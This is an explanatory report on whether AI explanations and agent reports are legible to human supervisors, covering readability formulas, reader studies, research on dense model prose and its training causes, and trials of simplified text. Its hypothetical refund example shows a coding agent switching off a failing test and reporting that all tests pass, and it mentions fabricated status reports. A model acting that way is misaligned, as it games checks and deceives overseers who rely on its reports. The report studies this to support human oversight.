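# How legible AI explanations are to their readers, and what that means for human oversight

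## What does it mean for an AI explanation to be legible?

A language model is a computer program that developers train on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. Chatbots and agents both run on language models. Agents can also run commands, edit files or search the web, and they work through a task in many steps with little help. People stay responsible for what these systems produce, and they do much of their supervising by reading. Human oversight (people's ability to understand, question, correct or stop an AI system) therefore depends in part on whether the supervisor can understand what the model has written.

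Four kinds of text reach that supervisor. The first is the answer itself, which may be a diagnosis, a translation or a block of code. The model often adds reasons for the answer. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning text that comes before the answer and can run to many pages. An agent that has finished a job also writes a report saying which files it changed, which checks it ran and what it left undone. The word "explanation" covers the reasons for an answer and the report on a job.

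A reader can check an AI's answer against the facts, and its report on a task against the finished work. The AI's stated reasons are harder to check because they describe a computation made up of billions of unlabeled arithmetic steps.

### Legible, readable, true, faithful, persuasive

An explanation is legible to the extent that its intended reader can understand and check it. Legibility depends on the reader, since the same report may be obvious to a senior programmer and useless to the product manager who has to approve the release. The reader also needs a way to check the explanation, which a statement like "the calculation is correct" doesn't provide, even though anyone can understand it. This report uses the narrower term "checkability" to mean whether a weaker judge can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones by reading them.

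Readability is how easy a text is to read on the surface. People often estimate it from the length of sentences and words, without testing any readers. Comprehension is what a reader has understood, measured by asking the reader questions or by testing their recall or performance on a task.

It is easy to confuse truth with faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer or action. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and writes that the applicant's income is too low. The income is low, but the applicant's postcode decided the outcome. The explanation is readable and true but unfaithful, and a supervisor who relies on it will look for discrimination in the wrong place.

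Finally, persuasiveness is how likely a text is to make its reader accept its conclusion. A fluent, confident explanation may be very persuasive even if its answer is wrong.

### One report in four versions

A hypothetical example shows how these properties combine. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the refund function of an online shop. The project has 40 tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. After the agent's change, 39 tests pass and the one for partial refunds fails. The agent switches that test off, so the next test run skips it and shows no failures. The agent then writes its report.

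| Version | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Clear and true | I fixed the bug in full refunds. The partial-refund test failed, so I switched it off. The other 39 tests pass. |
| Clear and false | I fixed the refund bug. All 40 tests pass. |
| Obscure and true | Refund path remediated; suite green modulo one partial-refund quarantine. |
| Obscure and false | Refund path remediated; suite green, partial-refund quarantine drained. |

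With the clear and true report, the supervisor can make an informed decision herself right away. She can hold the release, ask for a proper repair, or let it go because the shop never gives partial refunds.

The clear but false report is the most dangerous of the four for a reader who does not check it, because she understands it and comes away with a wrong belief. Its clarity helps a reader who does check. If the claim is "All 40 tests pass," she can refute it by running the tests once and seeing that 39 passed and one was skipped.

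The true but obscure report contains the warning, but a reader will only see it if she knows that "quarantining" a test means disabling it. Otherwise she has to ask the agent to rephrase the report. If she instead approves something she doesn't understand, the shop is no better off than if the agent had lied. The false and obscure report is even worse for her, because she doesn't know what it claims and so can't tell what evidence would count against it. Her only safe option is to set it aside and inspect the code.

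The table does not cover one more version: "I fixed the bug in full refunds, and 39 tests pass." This is clear and true, but a supervisor who does not know that there were 40 tests has no reason to ask about the missing one. Besides being true and simply written, a legible report must include what the reader needs to know to check it, such as the number of tests, the name of the one the agent switched off, and the command that runs them.

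### The Flesch-Kincaid formula

Readability is the cheapest of these properties to measure, because a program can do it by counting. The best-known measure is the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The result is a US school grade, so a score of 8 means a text for the eighth grade. To set the formula's weights, Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, tested 531 enlisted US Navy personnel on 18 passages from training manuals. They deleted every fifth word and had the sailors fill in the gaps (a cloze test). A passage belonged to a given grade if half of the sailors who read at that grade filled at least 35% of the gaps correctly. They then used regression to find the weights that best predicted those grades from the counts.

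Here are two sentences that an agent might put in a report.

- "I skipped one test because it failed." This has 7 words and 8 syllables: 0.39 × 7 + 11.8 × (8 ÷ 7) − 15.59 = 2.73 + 13.49 − 15.59 ≈ 0.6.
- "Verification excluded one nonconforming assertion." This has 5 words and 16 syllables: 0.39 × 5 + 11.8 × (16 ÷ 5) − 15.59 = 1.95 + 37.76 − 15.59 ≈ 24.1.

The Navy's passages averaged 170 words, so neither figure is very meaningful for a single sentence. But the formula correctly rates the plain sentence as easier, placing it below first grade and the pompous one above university level.

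Changing the first sentence to "I skipped no tests because none failed" makes it false, but it still has 7 words and 8 syllables and still scores 0.6. Shuffling the original words into "Failed because one I it test skipped" also leaves the score at 0.6, because word order doesn't affect it. Jargon can also score as easy to read if the words are short. "The mock bit the seam so the run went red" has ten one-syllable words and scores 0.1. In programmers' slang, a mock is a stand-in for a real component, a seam is a place where code can be swapped, and a red run is a failed one, but even a programmer couldn't tell from this sentence what went wrong. Real agents write similar sentences. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) quotes one from a coding session with Claude Opus 5: "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original."

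Mathematical work supports the view that the Flesch-Kincaid formula uses little information about a text. *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts* (2026) treats a text as a mixture of topics, each with its own vocabulary. Under that assumption, the score approaches a value that depends only on the mixture as the text gets longer. In *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal*, Ehara (2026) calculates that, with sentence length held constant, an increase of one grade means the words are about 15% rarer, which is close to one year's growth in a child's vocabulary. He interprets the grade as a measure of vocabulary rather than reading fluency, which grows at a different rate.

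A formula that predicts difficulty in existing texts may also be a poor guide to repairing them. In *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, Duffy and U'Ren (1982) rewrote eight passages so that the average score fell from 11.3 to 5.5, but Navy recruits understood them hardly any better. They suggested that good writers use short words and also organise well, give examples and mark transitions, so short words accompany clarity without causing much of it. Plain language is usually defined as writing whose wording, structure and design let its readers find, understand and use what they need, and the formula covers only part of the wording.

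### Measuring readers instead of texts

Comprehension questions come closer to what a supervisor needs. For example, an evaluator can ask her how many tests the agent switched off. A reader of the obscure report who answers "none" has missed something. But a reader of the clear but false report who answers "none" will get full marks if the evaluator checks answers only against the text, because she understood what the agent wrote. Questions also cover only what the evaluator thought to ask, and some readers already know the answer.

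In a recall test, the reader reproduces the content from memory. This identifies readers who seemed to follow but took nothing in. However, a person can repeat "one partial-refund quarantine" without knowing what it means. Supervisors also seldom need to recall a report, since they normally have it in front of them while they decide.

Reading time measures effort as it happens. In the largest test of this kind, *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 638 adults, 278 of them non-native speakers of English. The participants read paragraphs from Guardian news articles, either in the original or in a version simplified by language teachers. Native speakers read the simplified version 12 milliseconds per word faster, and non-native speakers 32 milliseconds faster. The researchers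 then tested whether a larger drop in difficulty score, under each of 20 scoring methods, went with a larger gain in reading ease, and for the most part it did not. The classic formulas, two commercial systems and six language models used as judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, all did poorly. Simple properties of words, such as length, frequency and predictability in context, did better.

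In oversight, reading time is also an ambiguous measure of legibility. A supervisor who reads a report quickly may find it clear or may be skimming, and one who reads slowly may be confused or may be checking the figures.

A simpler method is to ask people how easy they found a text, but their ratings mix several things together. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) examined the reasons raters gave for assigning 90 GPT-4 explanations to elementary, high-school or graduate level. Raters cited wording most often, but they also cited examples and analogies, and whether schools teach the topic at that level. So a rating partly reflects the topic, and a reader who finds a text easy may still not have understood it.

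Language models can stand in for human raters, though the two studies seem to conflict on how well they do it. Belem and colleagues compared readability measures with human labels on five English datasets. Their model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked best with each of three prompts. Its average rank was between 2.4 and 3.2, while the best traditional measure, a count of difficult words, averaged 8.6. Correlations with the human labels reached 0.73. Yet Llama 3.3 70B was also among the models that failed to predict reading ease in the eye-tracking study by Gruteke Klein and colleagues. The results probably differ because the eye-tracking study compared two versions of the same paragraph, which holds the topic constant. When the researchers dropped that control, most methods appeared to do better. A model judge may therefore agree with human raters largely because both respond to the topic, whereas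 a supervisor wants to know which wording is better for a given topic.

A model judge is also an odd substitute for a tired human reader. As Clark and colleagues point out, a model can attend to the whole of a very long text, while people forget parts of what they read. The judge can still follow a term that an agent defined forty messages ago, which a human reader may have forgotten.

### Asking a model for a reading level

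A reader who finds an explanation too hard can ask the model for an easier one. In *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control*, Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov (2024) tested whether such a request has an effect that readers notice. They used four open-weight models: Mistral-0.2 7B, Mixtral-0.1 8x7B, OpenChat-3.5 7B and Llama-3 8B. The models checked health claims, classified posts as hateful or not, and judged how the meanings of two sentences relate. They had to explain each answer in three sentences for a sixth-grade, middle school, high school or college student.

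Readability scores moved in the requested direction, though over a narrower range than the researchers had specified. Human readers did not notice the difference. Five annotators, all with a background in computational linguistics or machine learning, read 200 explanations of hate-speech labels by Mistral-0.2 and Llama-3 and judged which reading level each one suited. They chose the requested level 23.7% of the time, while guessing among the four equally common levels would give 25%. They also agreed very little with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the result reflects the vagueness of "high-school level" as much as the models' performance. These models are small by today's standards, and larger ones may follow such a request better. Still, the study gives good reason not to assume that readers notice when a readability score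 changes.

The explanations changed with the requested level while the answers stayed largely the same, so at least the wording of an explanation is not determined by whatever produced the answer. Hsu and colleagues leave open whether such explanations are faithful, meaning whether they represent the model's decision at all.

### What makes a model's explanation weak?

Another approach is to have trained evaluators grade explanations against a marking scheme. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, March 2025) provides such a scheme, along with about 26,000 explanations by people and six models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral. The people and models answered multiple-choice questions in commonsense reasoning, logical fallacies, reading comprehension and essay grading, and explained each choice.

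The scheme sorts explanations into three types, each building on the last. A commentary states a choice and a reason, a justification adds evidence, and an argument adds signs that the writer is trying to persuade, such as emotional appeals. Evaluators then answer yes-or-no questions about whether the text is grammatical, cohesive, coherent, concise and appropriate, whether its words suit the context, whether the evidence is plausible, and whether the writer's stance is clear.

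Two human experts and GPT-4o found few bad explanations, most of which were commentaries. The bad explanations written by models were nearly always too wordy, typically because they repeated details already given in the question. They rarely had problems with word choice or cohesion. The weak explanations by contract workers lacked coherence, and those by language-assessment professionals had faulty grammar.

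Padding is a defect in a text that someone has to check, because it takes attention from the sentences that matter. But the scheme measures little besides the quality of the writing. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues left out fidelity to the model's inner workings because they considered it too specific for a general-purpose tool, and they kept explanations of wrong answers in the data. On essay grading, the models chose the right answer only 48% of the time, yet bad explanations were rare there too. The evaluators must therefore have rated the explanations for many wrong answers as good.

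### Reliance, overreliance and error recovery

The hate-speech experiment raises a similar concern. After reading the explanations, annotators agreed with the model's label in 78.3% of cases, although both models matched the reference label only about half the time on the full dataset. Some of that gap may exist because people disagree about what counts as hateful, and the annotators may have had good reasons to agree with the model. The experiment also had no comparison group that saw the labels without explanations. To find out whether explanations help or mislead readers, researchers need to count acceptances of right and wrong answers separately.

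Reliance means accepting a model's output, and overreliance means accepting it when it is wrong. Error recovery is the share of wrong model answers that a person rejects and replaces with the right one. In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. A reviewer first sees the answers alone. In a second trial, with fresh questions, the reviewer sees each answer with a clear explanation.

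| | Answer only | Answer with clear explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 79 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 14 | 17 |
| Wrong answers rejected and put right | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong answers rejected, replacement also wrong | 2 | 1 |
| Overreliance | 70% | 85% |
| Error recovery | 20% | 10% |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 81% |

The explanations raise final accuracy by one point because the reviewer rejects fewer right answers, but they also halve her error recovery. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed error does. A missed error hardly matters for film recommendations, but for drug doses the result with explanations (the second column) is clearly worse. A team that recorded only accuracy would have mistaken it for an improvement.

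## Are the explanations of current models hard to read, and why?

The obscure reports in the refund example imitate a style that many users of coding agents complain about. Some call it "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes it as technical expressions such as "gated on" and "load-bearing", packed into very short statements about complicated relationships. Deng built a program that translates Claudish into ordinary English, which has had over a million views on X.

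The joke's popularity doesn't show how common the style is, or whether anything besides unfamiliar vocabulary makes it hard to read. To find out, Clark and colleagues collected text from 14 models in September and October 2026 and measured how often it contained features that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading.

### The models and the texts

Nine of the models are large, recent systems: four Claude models from Anthropic (Fable 5, Opus 5.5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), and two models with freely available weights, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. The other five are small versions of Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 at different stages of training, which helps in looking for a cause.

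The models wrote in three settings. In the chat setting, 12 of them discussed ten topics, such as renting a home or getting a first dog, with another model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) playing the user. In the coding setting, the nine large models searched five public software projects for bugs, fixed what they found and answered questions from a simulated owner. The owner saw the agent's messages but not its commands or the changed code, much like a supervisor who relies on reports. In the essay setting, all 14 models wrote persuasive essays on topics set for American school students.

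The analysis covered only the last message of each turn and excluded code blocks. In the coding sessions, that message is usually the agent's explanation of what it did.

### Six features that can slow a reader

All the examples in this table come from the models' own replies.

| Feature | Example | Why it can slow a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word sequence | "the existing xfailed lazy-intermediate Lookup behavior" | People spend longer on words that they don't expect. |
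| Long dependency | "The guitar sitting in the corner because you're still 'deciding' teaches you zero chords." | The reader must remember "guitar" for eight words before reaching its verb, "teaches". |
| Reduced object relative clause | "the job you hate" | "Job" is the object of "hate" but comes before it, and no "that" announces the clause. |
| Stacked nouns | "a horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader must work out which nouns belong together. |
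| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader may take "calendar" for a noun and have to start again. |
| Inanimate subject with an animate verb | "is_file() swallows that and returns False" | Functions can't swallow, so the reader must find another meaning (the function ignores an error). |

Clark and colleagues measured rare word sequences in two ways. They counted pairs of neighbouring words that never occur in a large collection of human text, and they calculated perplexity, which is how badly a simple statistical model predicts each word from the two words before it. If that model gives the *n* words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

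perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A text in which every word had a probability of 1 in 200 would have a perplexity of 200.

Longer sentences have room for longer dependencies, so the researchers compared sentences of similar length and weighted the results to match the mix of lengths in Wikipedia. They also dropped sentences of more than 30 words, so the measure excludes the sentences where readers are most likely to get lost.

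For the last two features in the table, a parser found candidates and an automated classifier selected which ones to count. The classifier accepted some ordinary English. One of the paper's examples of a noun used as a verb is "mirrors", from an essay in which a process "mirrors" real-world challenges, and few readers would find that hard to understand. A model with twice as many of these features is therefore not necessarily twice as hard to read.

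### Comparison with human writing

For comparison, the researchers used roughly similar human text: film and television subtitles for the chats, posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange for the coding sessions, and 2,934 high-scoring student essays. All nine large models used rare word sequences more often than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with animate verbs. In conversation, most also used longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more reduced object relative clauses.

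The finding about all nine models has a narrow basis because the researchers had matching human text for rare word sequences and inanimate subjects only in the essay setting. The subtitles and StackExchange posts couldn't serve as a comparison for rarity because they defined what counts as rare, and the researchers didn't run the classifier on them. The comparison therefore shows that the models used both features more than American students aged about 11 to 18, whom the models hadn't been asked to imitate. An adult journalist might also use these features more than the students did. We don't know how a coding agent compares with a human programmer on either feature.

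A second comparison controls for subject matter, because the models and people were writing about different things. A bug report needs more technical nouns than a film script, whoever writes it. To hold the meaning constant, the researchers paraphrased each of the models' sentences by translating it into Japanese and back into English with a translation model, NLLB-200. If "calendar it" came back as "put it on the calendar", the original model could have said the same thing without turning a noun into a verb.

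In all three settings, the original text from nearly all the large models had more unknown word pairs and higher perplexity than the paraphrases. Nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and relative clauses without "that" were also mostly more common in the original text. Relative clauses *with* "that" were more common in the paraphrases, which suggests that the models tend to leave out optional words.

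Machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, so human prose would probably lose some of these features too. But translation can't explain the whole difference, because the rare word sequences of the Llama models and the untuned Olmo model changed little or not at all. Clark and colleagues show the size of most differences only in charts, and their significance tests don't correct for the large number of comparisons. The similar results across models from four companies are more convincing than any single test.

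The essays showed smaller effects. After translation, their dependencies were about as long as before or slightly longer, and only two models had a significant change in stacked nouns. Clark and colleagues suggest this is because models compress more in long exchanges, and each essay answers a single request. The effects may also be smaller because school essays are written plainly and cover familiar topics. The data can't separate these explanations. Either way, the coding results matter more for oversight than the essay results.

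### Differences between models

The small Llama models and the first two stages of Olmo were closest to the students on rare word sequences and on both verb features. Among the Olmo versions, the base version, which has only learned to continue text, differed least from its paraphrases. The version trained to follow instructions differed more, and the version trained to reason at length ("Think") differed as much as the large models. All three have 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so size can't explain the increase.

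Claude Opus 5.5 had fewer difficult features than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons. In eight of those, the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The newer model evidently has an easier style, whether or not Anthropic intended it.

This is also the study's only comparison between a large model and its direct successor, and the successor was easier to read. Clark and colleagues start from the widespread feeling that AI text has recently become harder to understand. Their counts show that current models use many features that make text hard to read, but the sample includes no earlier generation of GPT or Claude, so the counts can't show that these features have become more common across models.

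### The missing readers

The study did not test these texts on human readers. The evidence that the features slow people down comes from older experiments on other sentences. The Physics arXiv Blog (2026), in *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why*, wrote that readers "are paying the price", which is a reasonable guess, but the researchers did not measure it.

In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on recordings of people's eye movements to predict how long a reader would spend on each word. They applied it to 496 articles by people and to rewrites of the same articles by a language model instructed to keep the information. The rewrites had longer and rarer words and a higher predicted reading time per word, but they were also shorter, so the predicted time for a whole text was slightly lower.

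The two studies seem to disagree about predictability. Cekini and colleagues found the rewrites more predictable in context, while Clark and colleagues found the word sequences of current models less predictable. The measures may explain this, since a word that is surprising given only the previous two words can be obvious given the previous two paragraphs. The texts also differ, and rewriting an article creates little need to invent terms. Both studies estimate difficulty without testing comprehension, so neither can show that readers misunderstood anything.

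The explanations may also become easier to read with practice. Deng says people who learn the style can follow an agent's output at once, and he has caught himself using expressions like "byte-identical". Clark and colleagues accept that readers may get used to some of these constructions, but expect others to remain hard because human memory is limited. Practice helps a programmer who works with agents all day more than a manager who reads one report a week.

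### Why might training produce dense text?

A model first learns to imitate human writing, which other people can usually follow, so the explanation Clark and colleagues propose concerns later training. In one kind, people compare a model's replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, so a confusing reply may lose the comparison. In another, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the final answer to a maths problem is right or whether code passes its tests. This reward does not depend on whether a person could follow what the model wrote.

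A model can also process only a limited amount of text at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and long texts are expensive to process. The researchers think these constraints favour wording that carries more information per token. They doubt that human feedback is responsible, because earlier research found that it rewards longer replies. The progression across Olmo's training stages fits their account, since the reasoning version wrote the densest text, but the stages also differ in other ways.

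They tested part of the idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model. Its task was to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. Most events allowed two correct sentences of different length, such as "gave his wife a gift" and "gave a gift to his wife", which is one token longer. The reward was

reward = (1 if the sentence is correct and properly formatted, otherwise 0) − λ × (number of tokens)

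where λ sets the price of each token. In half of the 24 training runs, the researchers also penalised the model for drifting away from its original behaviour, with a strength called β.

The mathematics predicts how strongly such a reward should favour the short version. If the short sentence saves Δ tokens, the best policy under the reward shifts the log odds of choosing it by

λ × Δ / β

If λ = 0.03, β = 0.04 and the short version saves one token, the shift is 0.75, which multiplies the odds of using the short version by about 2.1. A model that used each version half the time would come to use the short one 68% of the time, or 92% if λ were 0.1. When β is zero, nothing limits the preference, so it keeps growing for as long as training continues.

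The experiment broadly followed this prediction. With β at zero, every run that penalized tokens ended with the model almost always preferring the short version. The models dropped the optional "that" over 98% of the time in both "that" constructions they had trained on. With β at 0.04, the preference grew more gradually. People, by contrast, are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, so a model that always drops it omits it where it would help readers most.

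The habit also spread to phrases outside the training material, such as "sure (that)" and "so (that)", but hardly any further. Only one of four unrelated constructions shifted (from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof"), and only when β was zero. The models didn't learn to shorten "in order to" to "to", although this would have saved two tokens.

So a length penalty can change a model's grammar even when nobody asks for a terse style. But the same experiment gives some reason to doubt the larger claim about verifiable rewards. With no length penalty (λ = 0), a program still checked every answer, but the runs without a drift penalty showed no consistent preference for brevity. They ended up anywhere from never using the short version to always using it.

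Clark and colleagues could not observe how companies train large models, so they had to assume that this training penalizes length to a comparable degree. Dropping "that" from a sentence is also very different from writing "xfailed lazy-intermediate Lookup behavior", and results from a 1.5-billion-parameter model writing single sentences can't show that one leads to the other.

### Complaints about whole conversations

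Clark and colleagues parsed and translated one sentence at a time, so their counts miss problems that run across several sentences or messages. *Superhuman Articulacy as an LLM Safety Target*, an online post that treats unclear writing as an obstacle to supervising AI, lists several such problems from its author's work with coding agents.

Invented jargon is one reason the explanations are hard to read. Agents used terms like "3-submission backtest budget" and "deception-affordance example", and the author had to ask what each meant. A commenter guessed that the budget limited how many backtests each submission could use, counted over the last three submissions. That may be right, but a supervisor who has to guess may approve the wrong limit.

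Agents also use different terms for the same thing. "The report" becomes "the document" or "the deliverable" in the next line, and the reader can't be sure there is only one file. They shorten names that need to be exact. In one case, an agent left the ending "-visible-cot" off the name of a model in a settings file, and someone who typed the shorter name could have ended up with a different model.

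The broadest complaint in the post is that agents seem to write for someone who has watched every step. The post offers this as an impression, without evidence, but a commenter supplied an example. The description at the top of a program had said that only the first step worked. After the rest was finished, the model changed it to say, "All 8 steps run end-to-end." A reader who never saw the old description can't tell why the new one emphasizes this.

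According to the same post, agents also write too much. Text can be both long and compressed if it includes too many details and explains each too briefly. Opus 5 seems to have done this in Clark and colleagues' coding sessions. On nearly every measure, its writing had more features that make text hard to read than Opus 5.5's did. It was also the only model to reach the limit on total text, which it did in three of its five sessions. Asking such a model to be brief may only make the remaining sentences denser.

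### Who are the agents writing for?

One cause the articulacy post proposes is the way developers grade models during training. The grader is often another language model, and it receives the whole transcript, including the commands, their results and earlier messages. If the final message mentions a "backtest budget" without defining it, the grader can find the meaning earlier in the transcript, so it has no reason to penalize the model for leaving the definition out. After many rounds of training, the model may write as if every reader had the transcript. A commenter suggested showing the grader only a random fragment of the transcript, so that each message would have to make sense without the rest.

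Agents also write instructions for subagents (helper agents that take on parts of a job) and notes for their own later use when a conversation gets too long to keep in full. Wording that works for models may not work for people. Even if a model adapted its wording for people, it would lack information about how closely its user had been following. The author adds that good writing is hard to score, and that companies have had little commercial reason to try.

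These are an outsider's hypotheses, and the post reports no experiments. Still, a length penalty only encourages shorter phrases, while the idea about graders would explain why a model omits definitions even without such a penalty, since a grader that has read everything doesn't need them. Developers could test this idea by training two copies of a model, one with a grader that sees the whole transcript and one with a grader that sees only the final message, and giving both models' reports to people who haven't seen the transcripts.

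### Anthropic's advice to developers

Anthropic acknowledges much of this in *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, its guide for developers who build on the model. The guide warns that long sessions with many commands can lead to text that is hard to follow, with chains of arrows in place of sentences, deep technical detail, and references to thinking that the user never saw. The references to unseen thinking support the complaint about assumed context.

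As a remedy, the guide suggests an instruction that developers can add to their own. Under it, the model can write terse notes between commands, but should write the final summary for someone who has seen none of the work. The summary should start with the outcome, use complete sentences, and explain each file or setting separately. It should also leave out any labels the model made up while working: "The vocabulary you built up while working is yours, not theirs". Under another suggested instruction, the model should shorten the summary by cutting details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, while keeping the remaining sentences whole.

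This advice is sensible and fits the distinction between too much content and too much compression. The guide says the instruction mitigates the problem but gives no figures. Anthropic does describe a test of a different instruction, which tells the model to check its progress claims against actual results, and reports that fabricated status reports nearly disappeared. The company has therefore found that prompting makes reports more truthful, but no published measurement shows that it makes them easier to understand.

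Fable 5.1 seems to have a somewhat different fault. A tutorial from DAIR.AI Academy, *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1*, quotes an instruction from Anthropic against "mannered prose", meaning metaphor and flourish where a direct statement would do. Its examples include "a dial worth turning" instead of "a parameter worth varying" and "this point earns its keep" instead of "this point still matters".

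The second phrase has an inanimate subject with an animate verb, one of the features that Clark and colleagues counted. They suggest that models use such constructions because the alternatives take more tokens. But here the figurative version is a word longer than the plain one, and the dial phrase is no shorter than its plain version, so a preference for brevity can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the people or models that graded the training text rated this kind of phrase highly, though nobody has tested that. Anthropic now offers an even newer version, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*, so the habits may have changed again.

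OpenAI's models have the problem too. One commenter on the articulacy post had seen GPT-5.5 also assume too much context. Clark and colleagues found more rare word sequences and inanimate subjects in all three GPT-5.6 models than in the student essays, though they didn't test any Google models.

### Do readers object to something else?

Some of the hostility to AI text comes from knowing that AI wrote it, not from how it reads. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) cites several studies in which people trusted an author less after learning that AI had contributed, even though the text was no worse. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, describes similar results, including an experiment in which readers preferred news articles labelled as written by a human to identical ones labelled as written by a computer. If a label can lower people's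 opinion of a text, surveys on whether AI writing is unclear will partly measure opinions of AI itself.

Dibia's own study looked at 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. In about 4% of them, the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. These reviewers complained more than other critical reviewers about shallow content (by 0.90 standard deviations) and poor presentation (by 0.78). Some had evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist, but others used "AI-generated" as a general insult for formulaic writing. Readers of these books wanted more substance, whereas users of coding agents want dense explanations spelled out, so complaints about AI writing are not all evidence of the same fault.

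Prejudice against AI can't explain the results of Clark and colleagues, since a program did the counting. It's also a poor explanation for the complaints about coding agents, because those users chose to work with an AI and typically complained about having to ask what a phrase meant.

*We Dislike LLM Output, Not Because of Comprehension* (2026), a short philosophical essay, gives another reason for the dislike, which is that a model has nothing to lose and can't answer for its mistakes. Its users also can't inspect and repair it as they would an ordinary tool. The essay argues that colleagues write bad prose and make things up too, and that we can't see into their heads any better than into a model, but that they can be held accountable.

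The essay offers no data about what readers dislike, but it is right that clear prose doesn't make anyone responsible for the result. Someone still has to be responsible, and for now that is the person who approves the agent's work. The essay itself calls for practical intelligibility, meaning that people can diagnose errors and intervene, which a supervisor can't do without understanding terms like "3-submission backtest budget".

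## Does simpler wording help people understand?

Clark and colleagues counted features that make AI text hard to read, but they didn't test readers. Other researchers have tested readers, usually by giving one group an expert's text and another a language model's simpler version, then asking both the same questions. The texts are medical, scientific or legal, and none is a model's account of its own work. In most of these experiments, people understood the simpler version better. The gain varies from almost nothing to one extra right answer in every five questions.

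### Google's trial of simplified text

The largest of these experiments is Google's *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 31 short passages on six subjects, including biomedical research, housing contracts and English literature. They wrote two five-option multiple-choice questions about each passage without looking at the simplified version. The participants were adults in the United States who used English as their main language and had no training in the subject they read about.

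Each participant read all the passages on one subject. The researchers randomly assigned them to read the originals, the simplified versions or both. Only half of the groups could look back at the passage while answering questions.

The simplified passages came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast Google model. To find good instructions for it (a prompt), the researchers ran a loop in which other Gemini models graded its writing and revised the prompt:

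1. Gemini 1.5 Flash simplified 123 practice texts, which averaged 62 words.
2. Gemini Ultra rated the readability of each result from 1 to 10.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro split each original into single claims and looked for each claim in the simplified version. It also listed any new claims. Each error earned penalty points, such as 4 for an invented falsehood, 2 for a missing claim and 1 for a lost detail.
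4. The prompt received a score:

   score = average readability − (average penalty points ÷ 10)

5. Gemini 1.5 Pro revised the prompt to raise the score, and the loop started again.

The researchers stopped after 824 rounds, when the score had levelled off. They then picked one of the best prompts by hand and added four examples to it.

Guidroz and colleagues call the method "minimally lossy", but their formula penalizes losses only lightly. It subtracts 0.2 points for a missing claim and 0.1 for a lost detail. A prompt that makes every text one point more readable therefore scores higher even if every text loses four claims.

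When people could look back at the passages, they answered 48.2% of the questions correctly with the simplified versions and 44.3% with the originals, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). People who couldn't look back scored up to 9 points lower, but the gain from simplification was still about 4 points. On five-point scales, simplification raised people's ratings of how easy the task was by 0.33 and their confidence in their answers by 0.24.

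| Subject | Questions per reader | Gain (percentage points) | Extra right answers per reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 10 | 14.6 | 1.5 |
| Finance | 14 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| Aerospace and computing news | 8 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| Legal documents | 10 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| All six subjects | about 10 | 3.9 | 0.4 |

The paper reports 4,563 participants, but its tables add up to 4,813. Either way, each person answered 10 or 11 questions on average. The overall gain is therefore about two more correct answers for every five readers.

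Readers understood less than the raw scores suggest, because someone who guesses among five options will be right 20% of the time. If a reader either knows an answer or guesses at random, and *k* is the share of answers known, then

score = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 5

A score of 44.3% means readers knew about 30% of the answers, and 48.2% means they knew about 35%. Both figures are low for people who had the passage in front of them. The researchers point out that paid survey-takers have a reason to hurry, which probably lowered the scores in every group.

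Results also varied widely by subject. Guidroz and colleagues show the results for biology and literature only in a chart, but the other numbers allow a rough estimate. The six subjects had about the same number of readers, and four of them showed gains of 3.5 points or more. For the overall gain to be only 3.9 points, readers of biology and literature must have scored about two points lower on average with the simplified passages. That could easily be chance, and so could some of the smaller gains. The confidence interval for the biomedical passages extends about six points either side of the result (8.7 to 20.6 points). With groups of similar size, a gain of under four points in law or technical news is hard to distinguish from zero.

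### Which features cause the difficulty?

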